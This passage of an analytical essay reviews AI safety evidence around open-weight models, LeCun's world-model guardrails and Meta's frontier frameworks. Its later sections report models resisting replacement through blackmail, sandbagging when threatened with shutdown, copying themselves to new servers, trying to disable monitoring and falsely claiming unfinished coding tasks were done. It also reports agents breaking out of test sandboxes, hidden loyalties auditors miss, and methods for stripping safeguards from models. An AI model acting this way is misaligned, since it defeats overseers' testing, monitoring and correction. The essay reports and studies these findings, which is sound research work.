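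Lamerton and Roger then tried five ways to expose the model's loyalty, including asking it direct questions and writing the beginning of its answer for it. They varied how much the auditor knew beforehand.

| What the auditor knew | Highest detection rate for any method and model |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The circumstances that trigger the loyalty | 0% |
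| The politician, but not the circumstances | 17% |

Without the politician's name, an automated auditor that held longer conversations also could not reliably distinguish the loyal models from unaltered ones.

None of these methods used the models' activations, so the study leaves open whether white-box auditors would have failed. But it shows that adding more testers of the same kind may help very little, as in the earlier example of 500 reviewers and a rare cue.

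The loyalty was easier to find in the training data. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate samples of the data for anything worrying. It identified planted conversations even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though with more false alarms than at higher shares. Reviewers of Llama don't have the training data. They also have more possible sources of tampering to consider than Meta does because, as Casper and colleagues point out, many people may alter and republish an open model before it reaches a user, and any of them could add a hidden behaviour.

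In October 2026, the Canadian company Cohere found strange behaviour that nobody had admitted to planting in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a newer model from Alibaba. *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* describes the test, in which Cohere asked the model to write a rule for detecting malicious software. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools, and then tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing. The upload failed because the test machine had no outside connection.

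Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) reports that the file contained only a short test string and that the same prompt produced a normal answer when Cohere tried it again. Cohere could not determine whether the attempted upload was deliberate or a leftover from training. Researchers whom Bot Mutiny cites secondhand thought a leftover more likely. Cohere sells models for companies to run privately, so it gains from doubts about a Chinese competitor, but it did report that the behaviour was rare, occurring in fewer than one call in 100,000.

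At exactly that rate, a tester who made 1,000 calls would have a 1% chance of seeing an upload, and would need about 460,000 calls for a 99% chance. Users who together made 100 million calls would encounter about 1,000 uploads. Users may therefore run into such a flaw before testers do, but only someone recording the model's actions will notice it.

The Qwen case also shows how quickly copies spread before anyone finds a problem. The model had been available since 24 August, and people had downloaded it more than three million times, according to KIberblick's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026). Other developers had published compressed and adapted versions. Alibaba had not answered reporters' questions by 27 October.

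### Removing safeguards

Researchers had shown by 2023 that people could train the safeguards out of a language model, and newer models are still vulnerable. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open models and found ways to remove most of the safeguards from every one. The altered models lost no more than a tenth of their score on a test of general ability. Five of the 21 were versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened against such tampering.

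Developers can also remove safeguards by accident. Training a model further for a harmless purpose, such as answering questions about a company's products, may weaken its refusals without the developer noticing. This limits the value of outside review, because reviewers examine the original release.

How much harm a model can do without its safeguards depends on its abilities. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at hacking and at tasks related to biological threats. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that the resulting model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of biological risk. This was a test of marginal risk, but OpenAI was judging its own product.

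Such a result soon goes out of date. A year later, the UK AI Security Institute found that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking and related skills, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). If the gap stays that small, an ability that companies now restrict with filters and monitoring will be available in open models without either in less than a year.

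### Making models harder to alter

Casper and colleagues think that enough further training can undo any safeguard, so the practical aim is to make harmful changes slow and expensive.

*Deep Ignorance* tested keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model from the beginning. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and filtered material relevant to biological weapons out of the training text. A program first flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list. In the strictest version, the researchers removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pre-training data. In another, a small AI classifier checked some of the flagged documents again, and the researchers kept those it classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

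The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed. The models resisted 10,000 training steps (small adjustments of the weights) on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier defences, which developers add after pre-training, had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

The models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. Another defence helped against this, but nothing the team tried withstood an attacker who combined methods. They were also small models by the standards of 2025, and it is unclear whether larger ones, which learn more from each document, would need stricter filtering.

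Results since then have been mixed. Casper and colleagues cite one test in which filtering had little benefit for gpt-oss. Filtering seems to work best when developers remove an entire area of science from the training data. It has worked less well for narrow topics and for general tendencies, such as toxic language or a readiness to comply with harmful requests. Hacking is also hard to filter because the knowledge attackers need overlaps with what defenders need.

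*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) raises a theoretical objection. It measures resistance by the number of training steps an attacker needs:

τ = the smallest t for which average L(θₜ) ≤ ε

Here θₜ is the model's weights after t steps, L measures how badly the altered model performs the harmful task, and ε is the level of error the attacker will accept. A higher τ means a more resistant model. A developer cannot guarantee a high τ by using the usual measure of information to show that the weights contain very little about the dangerous data. That measure describes a whole training procedure, including the random choice of data, and gives no definite result for the one finished set of weights that a developer releases. A model that lacks some knowledge may also be quick to learn it. A chemist and a historian may both be ignorant of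 how to make a certain poison, but the chemist would probably learn sooner.

Outside scrutiny has worked well for tamper-resistant training. According to Hossain and colleagues, developers often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but when independent teams attack the models, even the best defences last only several hundred. Access to the hardened weights allowed these teams to correct a false belief about safety, though they did not supply a defence that works.

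### The record of open-source software

Open code also has a mixed record. Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, let attackers read passwords and keys from a server's memory. It reached users in March 2012, and nobody reported it until 2014. Shellshock, a flaw in the Bash command program, was discovered that same year, after about 25 years. Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging library that a huge number of companies used, lasted from 2013 to 2021. Anyone could have read the faulty code in those years, but too few people with the right skills did. Only a handful of developers maintained OpenSSL when Heartbleed was reported.

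Maintainers then fixed these flaws within days, although many organisations took much longer to install the fixes. An AI developer can rarely fix a fault that quickly if it comes from pre-training.

The backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool found in most versions of Linux, is a closer parallel to a hidden behaviour in a model. A contributor spent about two years winning the maintainer's trust and in early 2024 added the backdoor, a secret way into other people's computers. Most of it was hidden in files that looked like test data, which reviewers do not read line by line. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found it about five weeks later because logging in to his machine took half a second longer than usual. He was lucky to find it, but once he was suspicious he could trace the delay to specific code. Cohere noticed something odd about Qwen but had no comparable way to find out where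 it came from.

In 2026 AI tools brought a surge in newly found software flaws, and discoveries began to outpace repairs. Someone has to check each report, write a repair and make sure it breaks nothing else. If an AI tool reports 100 real flaws a week to a project whose volunteers can fix 20, the backlog grows by 80 every week. An attacker with a similar tool may find the same flaws in the meantime. Zuckerberg's argument that AI would help defenders close security holes quickly holds only if repairs keep up with discoveries.

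### Which flaws matter for loss of control

Scrutiny works best on flaws that appear often in ordinary use. In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment, the agent needed only a normal conversation to detect that a model flattered people, promoted itself or tried to make users emotionally attached to it. It detected excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but its success rate on the hardest group of models averaged 22.2% across all tools. Outsiders are also good at testing a specific claim, such as a developer's statement that nobody can remove a safeguard.

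The 2026 International AI Safety Report acknowledges that open weights let more people look for flaws, but its overall assessment of open weights focuses mainly on misuse. According to IISD's summary, *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*, the report finds that safeguards are improving but still have significant limitations, and that misuse is especially hard to prevent and trace when a model has open weights.

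For loss of control, the important flaws are an ability that a model does not show in tests, a loyalty to someone other than its user, and a tendency to resist correction in rare circumstances. In experiments by Taylor and colleagues and by Lamerton and Roger, auditors missed the first two. Reviewers may be even less likely to find such flaws in a model that can tell when it is being tested, as Meta's Muse Spark often could. Open weights are most promising for finding hidden abilities, because a little training can bring them out. Researchers have no equally dependable way to bring out a hidden tendency, and filtering has so far removed knowledge better than tendencies.

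Flaws that researchers deliberately train into a model may be a poor guide to flaws that arise on their own. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that their planted flaws are easier to find than natural ones, because narrow training leaves clear traces in the model's activations. Taylor and colleagues think theirs could be harder to find, because they trained their models to underperform without reasoning about it. A model that planned to hide its abilities might write the plan down where an auditor could read it.

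## LeCun's departure from Meta and tests of planning with world models, 2025 to 2026

In November 2025 LeCun told Zuckerberg that he was leaving Meta, as Dina (2026) recounts in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. He left at the end of the year, and his new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, now promises machines that plan within built-in guardrails. Meta no longer makes that promise, and Zuckerberg's 2026 essay relies instead on many AI systems keeping one another in check.

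### From Meta to AMI Labs

FAIR, the research laboratory LeCun had set up at Meta, was already in decline. Former employees told Fortune (2025) that it had been "dying a slow death" because the company prioritized commercial AI teams, and in October Meta cut about 600 jobs. LeCun's ideas may have had little effect on the models Meta released. According to a podcast summary on the website Lifeboat, he had "zero technical influence on Llama".

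LeCun became AMI's executive chairman and chose Alexandre LeBrun, founder of the French health-technology company Nabla, as chief executive. In December, Fortune (2025) reported that the company hoped to raise €500 million, about $586 million. On 10 March 2026, AMI announced that it had raised $1.03 billion. The deal valued the company at $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). The investors included Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office.

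AMI's claims about safety are brief. LeCun said its systems would be "safer and, in a way, more controllable" than language models, as reported by EDB, Singapore's economic development agency. On its website, AMI Labs promises AI that plans its actions "subject to safety guardrails", nearly the wording LeCun used in 2025. The website includes no method for building the guardrails and no test of them. LeCun described prototypes that detect impossible events in video, such as a thrown ball turning into a cube. Detecting such events takes a good world model but does not involve a guardrail. In September 2026 Michael Rabbat, who worked on world models at Meta and now leads that work at AMI, said the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

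Researchers at Meta continued to work on JEPA after LeCun left, but this does not show that the company's Muse models use any part of his design. A Muse model would count as objective-driven only if it planned with a world model and fixed cost functions. Meta trained Muse Glimmer on Muse Spark's outputs, which is common practice with language models and needs no world model. Muse is therefore more likely to be a family of language models with safety added by fine-tuning, though this one training step is not conclusive evidence.

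### Planning with a robot arm

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), which LeCun co-wrote, describes a world model that Meta used to control real robot arms in 2025. The researchers trained it in two stages. First, they trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video and a million images to predict the representations of parts they had hidden. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, with about 300 million weights, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm and a record of the arm's movements. The predictor learned how a movement would change the encoder's representation of the scene.

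To give the arm a task, the researchers showed it a picture of the desired result. The planner then looked for the actions a that minimised

Cost(a) = |Pred(s, a) − s_goal|

Here s represents the present scene, Pred(s, a) is the predicted representation after the actions, and s_goal represents the picture. The bars stand for the distance between the predicted representation and s_goal, summed over all their numbers. The planner sampled 800 possible movements, kept the best, sampled again near those, and repeated this ten times. The arm made the chosen movement, and the planner started again from a new camera image. Each action took 16 seconds to plan.

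Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories absent from its training data, with ten attempts at each task in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a model trained to imitate recorded robot movements.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
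| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

With only 20 attempts per task, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the advantage over Octo is large on most tasks. The researchers also tried planning with Cosmos, a model that generates video. Planning with Cosmos took four minutes per action, even with a tenth as many samples, and never succeeded in picking up an object and placing it. This supports LeCun's view that predicting abstract features works better for planning than predicting pixels.

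For the pick-and-place tasks, however, people did part of the planning by supplying two intermediate pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. The researchers also had to try several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

The cost function contained no guardrail. Assran and colleagues limited each movement to about 13 centimetres, but they did so because larger movements were unlike those in the model's training data. The 16-second planning time would also be a problem around people, since a person can walk more than 20 metres in that time and LeCun's design relies on frequent replanning to deal with changes.

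A kitchen robot would have to anticipate people as well as objects. Assran and colleagues tested this by showing the model videos of people cooking and having it name the action that would begin one second later. On average across the types of action, the right answer was among its five best guesses 39.7% of the time, which was 44% better than the previous best model. A robot could avoid a person's hand without predicting its exact next action. But the model's accuracy fell when it had to predict more than a second ahead.

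### Better planners in 2026

In October 2026 Meta published the weights and code of RoboJEPA, a family of larger world models for robots. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained models with 22 million to 8 billion weights on about 15,000 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. They gave the robot only a picture of the finished task, with no intermediate steps. The largest model grasped an object in 67% of attempts, lifted it in 50%, and picked it up and placed it elsewhere in 27%. These figures are not directly comparable with V-JEPA 2's because the robot had less help. Planning several steps took a few seconds on multiple processors. The planner again minimised only the distance to the goal picture.

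The researchers found that prediction error falls with training in a regular way:

Error(C) = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C)

C is the amount of computation used in training, and E is the error that would remain however much computation they added. They estimated A, α, γ and E from models with up to 2 billion weights, and the formula closely predicted the errors of larger models. On recordings from a real robot, E was about 0.2, and the largest models' errors were already close to that. Training the models to predict ten steps ahead instead of two lowered E, so E is not a permanent limit.

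Regular improvement would help engineers decide when a world model is good enough to use in a guardrail. But the formula describes average error, and a guardrail can fail because of one rare error about a hand or a knife.

In simulation, models could move an arm to a chosen position after about 10²⁰ computing operations of training. They needed about ten times as much training to begin moving around a kitchen appliance, and about a hundred times as much to begin pushing an object towards a target. An arm may therefore move well long before its world model can predict what it will knock over.

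Distant goals are still a major difficulty. In *LeWAM* (2026), a planner completed Push-T, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, in 94.7% of attempts when the goal was 25 steps away and 43.3% when it was 100 steps away. The success rate of the planner it was compared with dropped from 68.7% to 2.7%. Errors build up as a model predicts from its own predictions, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with plan length.

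Changing the representation can greatly improve planning. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) organises its predictions around objects and reached 86.1% success across four kinds of robot-arm task, compared with 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1, the successor to Meta's 2025 model. An object-based representation might also suit guardrails, because a rule about knives is easier to apply if the model represents the knife separately from its surroundings. But the robot-arm results measure only success at reaching a goal, so they do not show that such a rule would work.

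### Guardrails inside a learned world model

Other researchers have tested safety rules in learned world models, usually with a latent safety filter, which checks the planner's proposed action using the world model's internal, or "latent", representation. If the action fails this check, a backup action such as braking replaces it. LeCun's guardrails would instead score plans during the search, so that the planner could find a safer route itself. Both methods depend on what the representation contains.

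*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) explains how to train such a filter. A classifier first learns to recognise failures in the representation. The filter then trains on futures that the world model predicts, and learns which states still allow the robot to avoid a failure. This lets the filter handle harms that are hard to express as a distance, such as spilling a drink. *AnySafe* (2025) lets people specify a failure while the robot is in use by giving the filter an image of it. The filter treats a predicted state as a failure if its similarity to the image exceeds a threshold. This fits LeCun's claim that engineers could add a guardrail without retraining the world model, at least for harms that a picture can show.

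Safety filters trained on a world model's imagined futures also learn the model's mistakes. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) points out that the filters rely on these futures both in training and when checking an action. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), robots behaved unsafely when the world model's representation left out information needed to recognise the hazard.

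The most direct evidence about a JEPA planner comes from a test in a simulated maze. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) used a world model from a paper that LeCun co-wrote. The planner pushed a ball through a U-shaped maze containing a randomly placed block. It received the ball's position and speed, and camera images that showed the block. An action counted as dangerous if the ball would touch a wall or the block during the action or while braking afterwards.

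The researchers tested three filters. The first used the planner's own representation. The second used a representation from a world model that they had also trained to predict danger. The third had its own encoder, trained only on examples of safe and dangerous actions.

Each filter gave an action a danger score and refused it if the score reached a threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers took one dangerous action from each of 598 recorded runs and ranked their scores from lowest to highest. They wanted to let through at most 2% of dangerous actions, so they calculated

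k = ⌊0.02 × (598 + 1)⌋ = 11

The brackets mean rounding down. The eleventh-lowest score became the threshold, so only ten of the 598 dangerous actions scored below it. If a new dangerous action comes from the same distribution as those 598, its chance of getting through is at most 2%. This limit holds even for a poor filter, but a poor filter will block many more safe actions.

| | No filter | Planner's representation | Representation also trained on danger | Separate safety encoder |
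|---|---|---|---|---|
| All dangerous actions accepted | – | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Dangerous actions involving the block accepted | – | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | – | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Goals reached, where reachable | 72% | 39% | 32% | 72% |
| Runs ending in contact with a wall | 37% | 1% | 0% | 6% |
| Runs ending in contact with the block | 11% | 3% | 1% | 1% |

The first three rows come from recorded random actions, and the rest come from 150 runs with the planner. Without a filter, almost half the runs ended in a collision. Every filter prevented most of these collisions, so safety checks inside a learned world model can work.

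The filter that used the planner's representation met its 2% target but was almost insensitive to the block's position. Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block stood, so that the same push was safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. The filter classified both scenes the same way in every pair. The camera had recorded the block, but the encoder had left it out of the representation. The filter could still avoid walls using the ball's position, so its overall error rate did not reveal the problem.

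The blind filter also did not have the most collisions. It stopped the ball so often that the planner failed to reach the goal in most runs. The separate encoder distinguished the two scenes in 86% of pairs. With it, the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter, although more runs ended at a wall.

To see why a poor representation makes a filter so cautious, suppose it treats 90 safe pushes and one dangerous push as the same situation. A filter that gives one verdict for the whole group has to refuse all 91 to prevent the dangerous one. Mootz and colleagues measured this as

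Overlap = safe actions grouped with at least one dangerous action / all safe actions

The overlap was 96–97% for the planner's representation and 44–46% for the separate encoder. A filter with a trained classifier can also distinguish actions within a group, so it does not have to refuse as many actions as these figures suggest.

The second filter tests an idea from LeCun's 2022 paper, which suggested adding outputs during training so that a representation keeps chosen information. Here the added output predicted danger, but the filter distinguished only 10% of the pairs. The researchers did only one training run, with one setting, so a stronger emphasis on safety might have worked better. Their result supports giving the guardrail its own representation of the world, as in Bengio's proposal for a separate Scientist AI, rather than having it share the planner's.

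### What the experiments leave out

The maze experiment did not test alignment researchers' warning that planners exploit their world models' errors. Mootz and colleagues set their thresholds using random actions and left it to future work to extend the guarantee to actions that a planner proposes. They cite earlier findings that world models hallucinate and that robots can act unsafely when they rely on predictions outside their training data, which establish that the errors exist. To show that a planner exploits them, researchers would have to compare the world model's errors on the plans the planner chooses with its errors on random plans, and see whether the gap grows as the search gets better.

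The chance that a filter will miss at least one dangerous action also grows with the number of such actions proposed. If a planner proposed ten in one run and the filter had an independent 2% chance of missing each, the chance of at least one getting through would be about 18%. At the 15.3% rate for the block, it would be about 81%.

The dangers in the maze were all physical and nearly immediate, so the researchers could label every action by running the simulator and checking whether the ball hit something. That method doesn't work for plans that would mislead a customer or damage a friendship over several months. The guardrails LeCun considered most important, submission and empathy, would need labeled examples of such plans, and none of these experiments tested either one.

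None of the tests involved a planner more capable than the people overseeing it. The researchers understood the maze completely, and the planner could only push a ball. It could not foresee that someone might switch it off, so we cannot infer from its good behaviour whether a planner that could foresee a shutdown would allow one. The experiments most strongly support LeCun's simple rules, such as keeping a knife away from people, provided the representation includes the people.

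### LeCun on the agents that broke out

In his 2026 conversation with Manyika, LeCun says he has no doubt that machines will eventually match people in every domain. He nevertheless called fears of extinction "extremely destructive" in May 2026, arguing that they were making some high school students depressed, according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026).

That summer, AI agents from several companies broke into outside systems during tests. LeCun discussed these incidents in a Fortune interview published on 1 October, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). The article uses "zero concerns" for the incidents, including the one in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, although the headline applies the phrase to extinction. On extinction, the article reports that LeCun was not worried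 "at all".

LeCun called the incidents "totally preventable" and blamed the companies' test environments, which he described as "leaky and horribly designed". "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. In his view, many AI laboratories don't understand cybersecurity. He also said people working on AI safety often have an agenda, and called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "deluded".

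He is right that better containment could have prevented the break-ins. His explanation may cover most of what went wrong in the incidents at Meta and Anthropic, which began with configuration errors. An agent told to attack a practice target can hit a real one if engineers connect the agent to the wrong network.

But a hole in a sandbox explains only how an agent got out, not why it looked for a hole or what it did afterwards. A different agent in OpenAI's sandbox might have reported the vulnerability instead of using it, or stopped before attacking another company. Fixing either the sandbox or the agents could therefore have prevented the break-in. Fixing only the sandbox would leave the agents just as ready to attack, which matters because customers use agents outside sandboxes, with access to the internet and the customers' own accounts.

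LeCun's remark that the agents did what they were asked to do is also hard to reconcile with his own complaint that a prompt specifies an objective only weakly. If agents can satisfy a request by breaking into another company, the request failed to rule out an action that the people who made it did not want. LeCun's guardrails are meant to rule out such actions, so the incidents support his case for changing the agents as well as his case for better sandboxes.

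They also expose a weakness in his plan to find good guardrails by trial and error in sandboxes. Testing a planner with faulty guardrails would require a sandbox it could not escape, and he himself said that several leading companies had failed to build one for their existing agents.

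## How Meta restricted its promise of openness, February 2025 to early August 2026

In April 2024, Zuckerberg did not make clear what sort of new ability would lead Meta to keep a model closed, or who would decide. In February 2025, Meta published rules for such decisions and said it still intended to release its models openly. In April 2026, it launched its most capable model without publishing the weights.

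### The Frontier AI Framework of February 2025

The rules, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), followed from safety commitments the company had signed in May 2024. They covered catastrophes caused by cyberattacks and by chemical or biological weapons. For each kind, Meta described threat scenarios, such as a small group with little training acquiring the skills to make a known biological weapon. Staff would then test how much a new model helped someone carry out the scenario.

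The result placed the model at one of three levels. If the model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, the risk was critical, and Meta would stop developing it until it found adequate safeguards. If the model gave significant help but did not make the scenario possible, the risk was high, and Meta would not release it until safeguards had lowered the risk. Any other model fell into the third level, and Meta could release it.

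Meta defined "uniquely" to mean that the scenario would not happen without this particular model. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, asked whether a model would still count if another model could do the same. On a literal reading it would not, so Meta could have kept developing a dangerous model if a competitor already had one.

The framework did not list loss of control among its risks and had no obvious place for it. Its scenarios covered what human "threat actors" might do with a model, but not a model acting against everyone's wishes. It mentioned deception only as something that might spoil a test. Meta wrote that it would focus on the most urgent outcomes instead of "theoretical risks from particular capabilities". In his letter of July 2024, Zuckerberg had counted loss of control among the harms that openness would help to prevent, but the framework had no test for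 whether a model posed that danger.

Meta still gave outside scrutiny as a reason for publishing weights. It wrote that open release let "the broader community" assess its models independently, and that it intended to continue.

### Zuckerberg's note on personal superintelligence

Zuckerberg was more cautious in *Personal Superintelligence*, a note he published on 30 July 2025. Superintelligence usually means AI that is far better than people at almost all intellectual work. He wanted everyone to have one that served their own goals, and contrasted this with the approach of companies that would direct such systems centrally. But he wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

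On a call with investors the same day, he said his thinking had not changed much, because Meta had never published everything it built. He expected the company to keep releasing leading open models but gave two reasons for holding some back. The largest models were becoming impractical for most outsiders to run, so publishing them might mainly help competitors, and real superintelligence would raise different safety concerns.

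In his 2024 letter, Zuckerberg argued that openness would make AI safer by exposing its faults. By that reasoning, a more dangerous model should have been a stronger candidate for publication, but by July 2025 he was treating greater danger as a reason to hold a model back. The two positions are compatible if his new concerns were about misuse, because releasing the weights can add to that risk. If he meant loss of control, he needed to explain why scrutiny would no longer help. He did not say which he meant. His remark about competitors was a clearer change, since he had written in the letter that releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's business.

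### The closed release of Muse Spark

On 8 April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs. Fortune (2026) reported the company's claim that it could match Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's previous model, with less than a tenth of the computing power. People could use Muse Spark through Meta AI, the company's assistant, but could not download it.

In its safety post that day, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta gave no reason for withholding the weights. It wrote only that the same standards applied to open models, closed models and models that developers use through an API, a connection to the company's computers.

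Meta had a commercial reason to restrict openness. *Life After Llama* reports that Meta was already running a private preview of an API, which put it in competition with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for business customers. Zuckerberg's 2024 argument that Meta could afford to give Llama away does not apply to a company that sells access to its models. The article also reports concern among developers, many of whom had built projects on Llama.

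Meta's own test results would also have given it a safety reason to withhold the weights. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, rated the model's chemical and biological risk as high before safeguards. The report then lowered the rating to "moderate or lower" because Meta AI refuses dangerous requests and the company watches for persistent misuse. In one test of questions relevant to biological weapons, the deployed system refused 98% of the time. Neither safeguard would stop someone who had the weights and could retrain the model.

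Meta left malicious fine-tuning out of the assessment because it assumed that users would not have the weights. The April results therefore support the closed release but provide very little evidence on whether an open release would have been safe.

### Loss of control in the 2026 framework

The new rules that Meta published with Muse Spark, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, replaced those of 2025.

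| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control |
| Main standard | The model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario | The model could "substantially contribute" to one |
| Critical risk | Stop development | Develop with mitigations |
| High risk | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Moderate risk or lower | Release | Deploy |

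The new standard covers more models, since a model can contribute to a disaster that would have been possible without it. The consequences sound milder partly because they are worded differently. The 2025 rules already let Meta resume development or release a model once safeguards had reduced the risk. Under both versions, Meta decides whether the safeguards are good enough. In 2026 it assigned that decision to its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk.

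Meta also dropped the sentence saying it intended to keep releasing models openly. It still described transparency as a benefit of openness, but now wrote about sharing weights where this was consistent with the framework.

Like the International AI Safety Report, Meta used the term "loss of control" only for cases in which people have no practical way to regain control. It chose two safeguards that people already have and asked how a model might defeat them, rather than trying to list the disasters that might follow a loss of control, many of which it considered unforeseeable.

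One safeguard is testing before release. It could fail if AI speeds up AI research so much that new abilities appear faster than staff can test for them, or if a model behaves differently while being tested. The other is automated monitoring of a model in use, which could fail if the model disables the monitor or learns to evade it.

Meta first gives a model fairly simple tests of the relevant abilities, such as whether it can complete software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more, or pursue a hidden task alongside the one it was given. If the model does well enough on any of them, Meta runs more realistic tests and also considers how inclined the model is to misbehave.

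This treats the problem much more specifically than Zuckerberg's letter does, and it relies neither on publishing weights nor on keeping them private. Meta wrote that cyberattacks and weapons were more likely to involve hostile users, whereas loss of control might be about equally likely with any type of deployment, including use inside the company. By this account, keeping Muse Spark closed reduced the danger of misuse much more than the danger of losing control.

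The framework covers containment only as an "emerging" area. Meta mentioned models that copy their own weights to another server or acquire money and computing power, but considered the available tests too immature to affect a model's risk rating.

### What the tests found

Meta compared Muse Spark with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, three leading models of the time. The table shows some of the results on loss of control and the levels Meta used as warning signs.

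| Test | What it measures | Muse Spark | Warning level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified, hard tasks | Software problems that take a person over an hour | 42.9% | About 50% |
| MLE-Bench | Medals in past machine learning competitions | 15.8% | 60% |
| SHADE-Arena, no monitor | Completing a main task and a hidden one | 36.2% | 60% |
| SHADE-Arena, monitored | The same without being caught | 8.8% | 60% |
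| Agentic Misalignment | Harmful acts to protect a goal or avoid replacement | 47.7% | Above 50% |
| MASK | Honesty under pressure | 89.1% | Below 40% |

The first two results suggested that Muse Spark could not yet take over AI research. In the machine learning competitions, it had 24 hours per task but submitted its work after about four hours on average.

Muse Spark was also clumsy at hiding a second task. It completed 81.7% of the main tasks in SHADE-Arena when it had no hidden task, but only 49.2% when it had one, because it often finished the hidden task and submitted without returning to the main one. When the monitor could also read its written reasoning, Muse Spark completed both tasks undetected less than 2% of the time. It did better in one of four other stealth tests, in which an email assistant tries to leak confidential information by working out which messages the company monitors.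 It succeeded in 62% of runs, well above the human baseline.

Muse Spark's worst result was on Agentic Misalignment, a test in which the model runs a simulated company's email and can avoid being replaced or having its goal changed only through blackmail, spying or letting someone die. Muse Spark took a harmful action in 47.7% of 234 cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 51.5%, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. The margin of error for Muse Spark runs from 42.8% to 52.5%, so its true rate could be above or below Meta's 50% limit. Exceeding the limit would not necessarily have blocked the release, because Meta applies it only to models that have reached certain levels of ability.

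Meta pointed out that these scenarios leave the model no ethical way to keep its goal, and that Meta AI did not let Muse Spark act as this kind of agent. The results still bear on LeCun and Russell's argument about the coffee robot, because a language model with no built-in survival drive acted to prevent its own replacement in nearly half the cases, although the test's designers had made harm the only way to do this.

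### Underperforming on purpose

Meta paid particular attention to sandbagging, since a model that hides dangerous knowledge in a test could receive too low a rating. When researchers told Muse Spark to do badly on questions about chemistry and biology but answer general questions normally, its score on those subjects fell by about 32 percentage points, while its general score fell by less than one. A simple monitor that read the model's reasoning detected more than 90% of the successful attempts to sandbag and raised false alarms less than 5% of the time.

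The researchers then stopped asking the model for bad answers and only described what would happen if it answered well. At the lowest pressure, they told it that the test would inform decisions about its future. At the highest, they told it that Meta had terminated earlier versions for showing too much expertise and would shut this one down immediately if it did the same.

| Pressure | Runs with reasoning about hiding or limiting ability | Average fall in score |
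|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.2% | 2.4 points |
| Medium | 5.6% | 2.0 points |
| High | 15.2% | 3.6 points |

The fall was statistically significant in two of the six sets of questions. Meta called this "emerging evidence" of sandbagging without instructions to do so. The effect is small, and the prompts came close to suggesting a motive. But failing a test for dangerous knowledge can help any model stay in use, so even a weak tendency to sandbag matters if it grows in later models.

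Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, ran its own experiments on Muse Spark for Meta. When the model had goals but was not under strong pressure to pursue them, it misrepresented or concealed something in an average of 8% of runs. The rate reached 30% in impossible coding tasks, which the model falsely claimed to have finished. Under strong pressure to pursue its goal, it "often" copied itself to a new server and replaced its intended successor. It also tried to switch off monitoring at what Meta called significant rates. The scenarios were artificial and lacked realistic defences, so the results show how the model tends to behave under pressure but don't show that it could escape from a real company.

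### A model that recognised its tests

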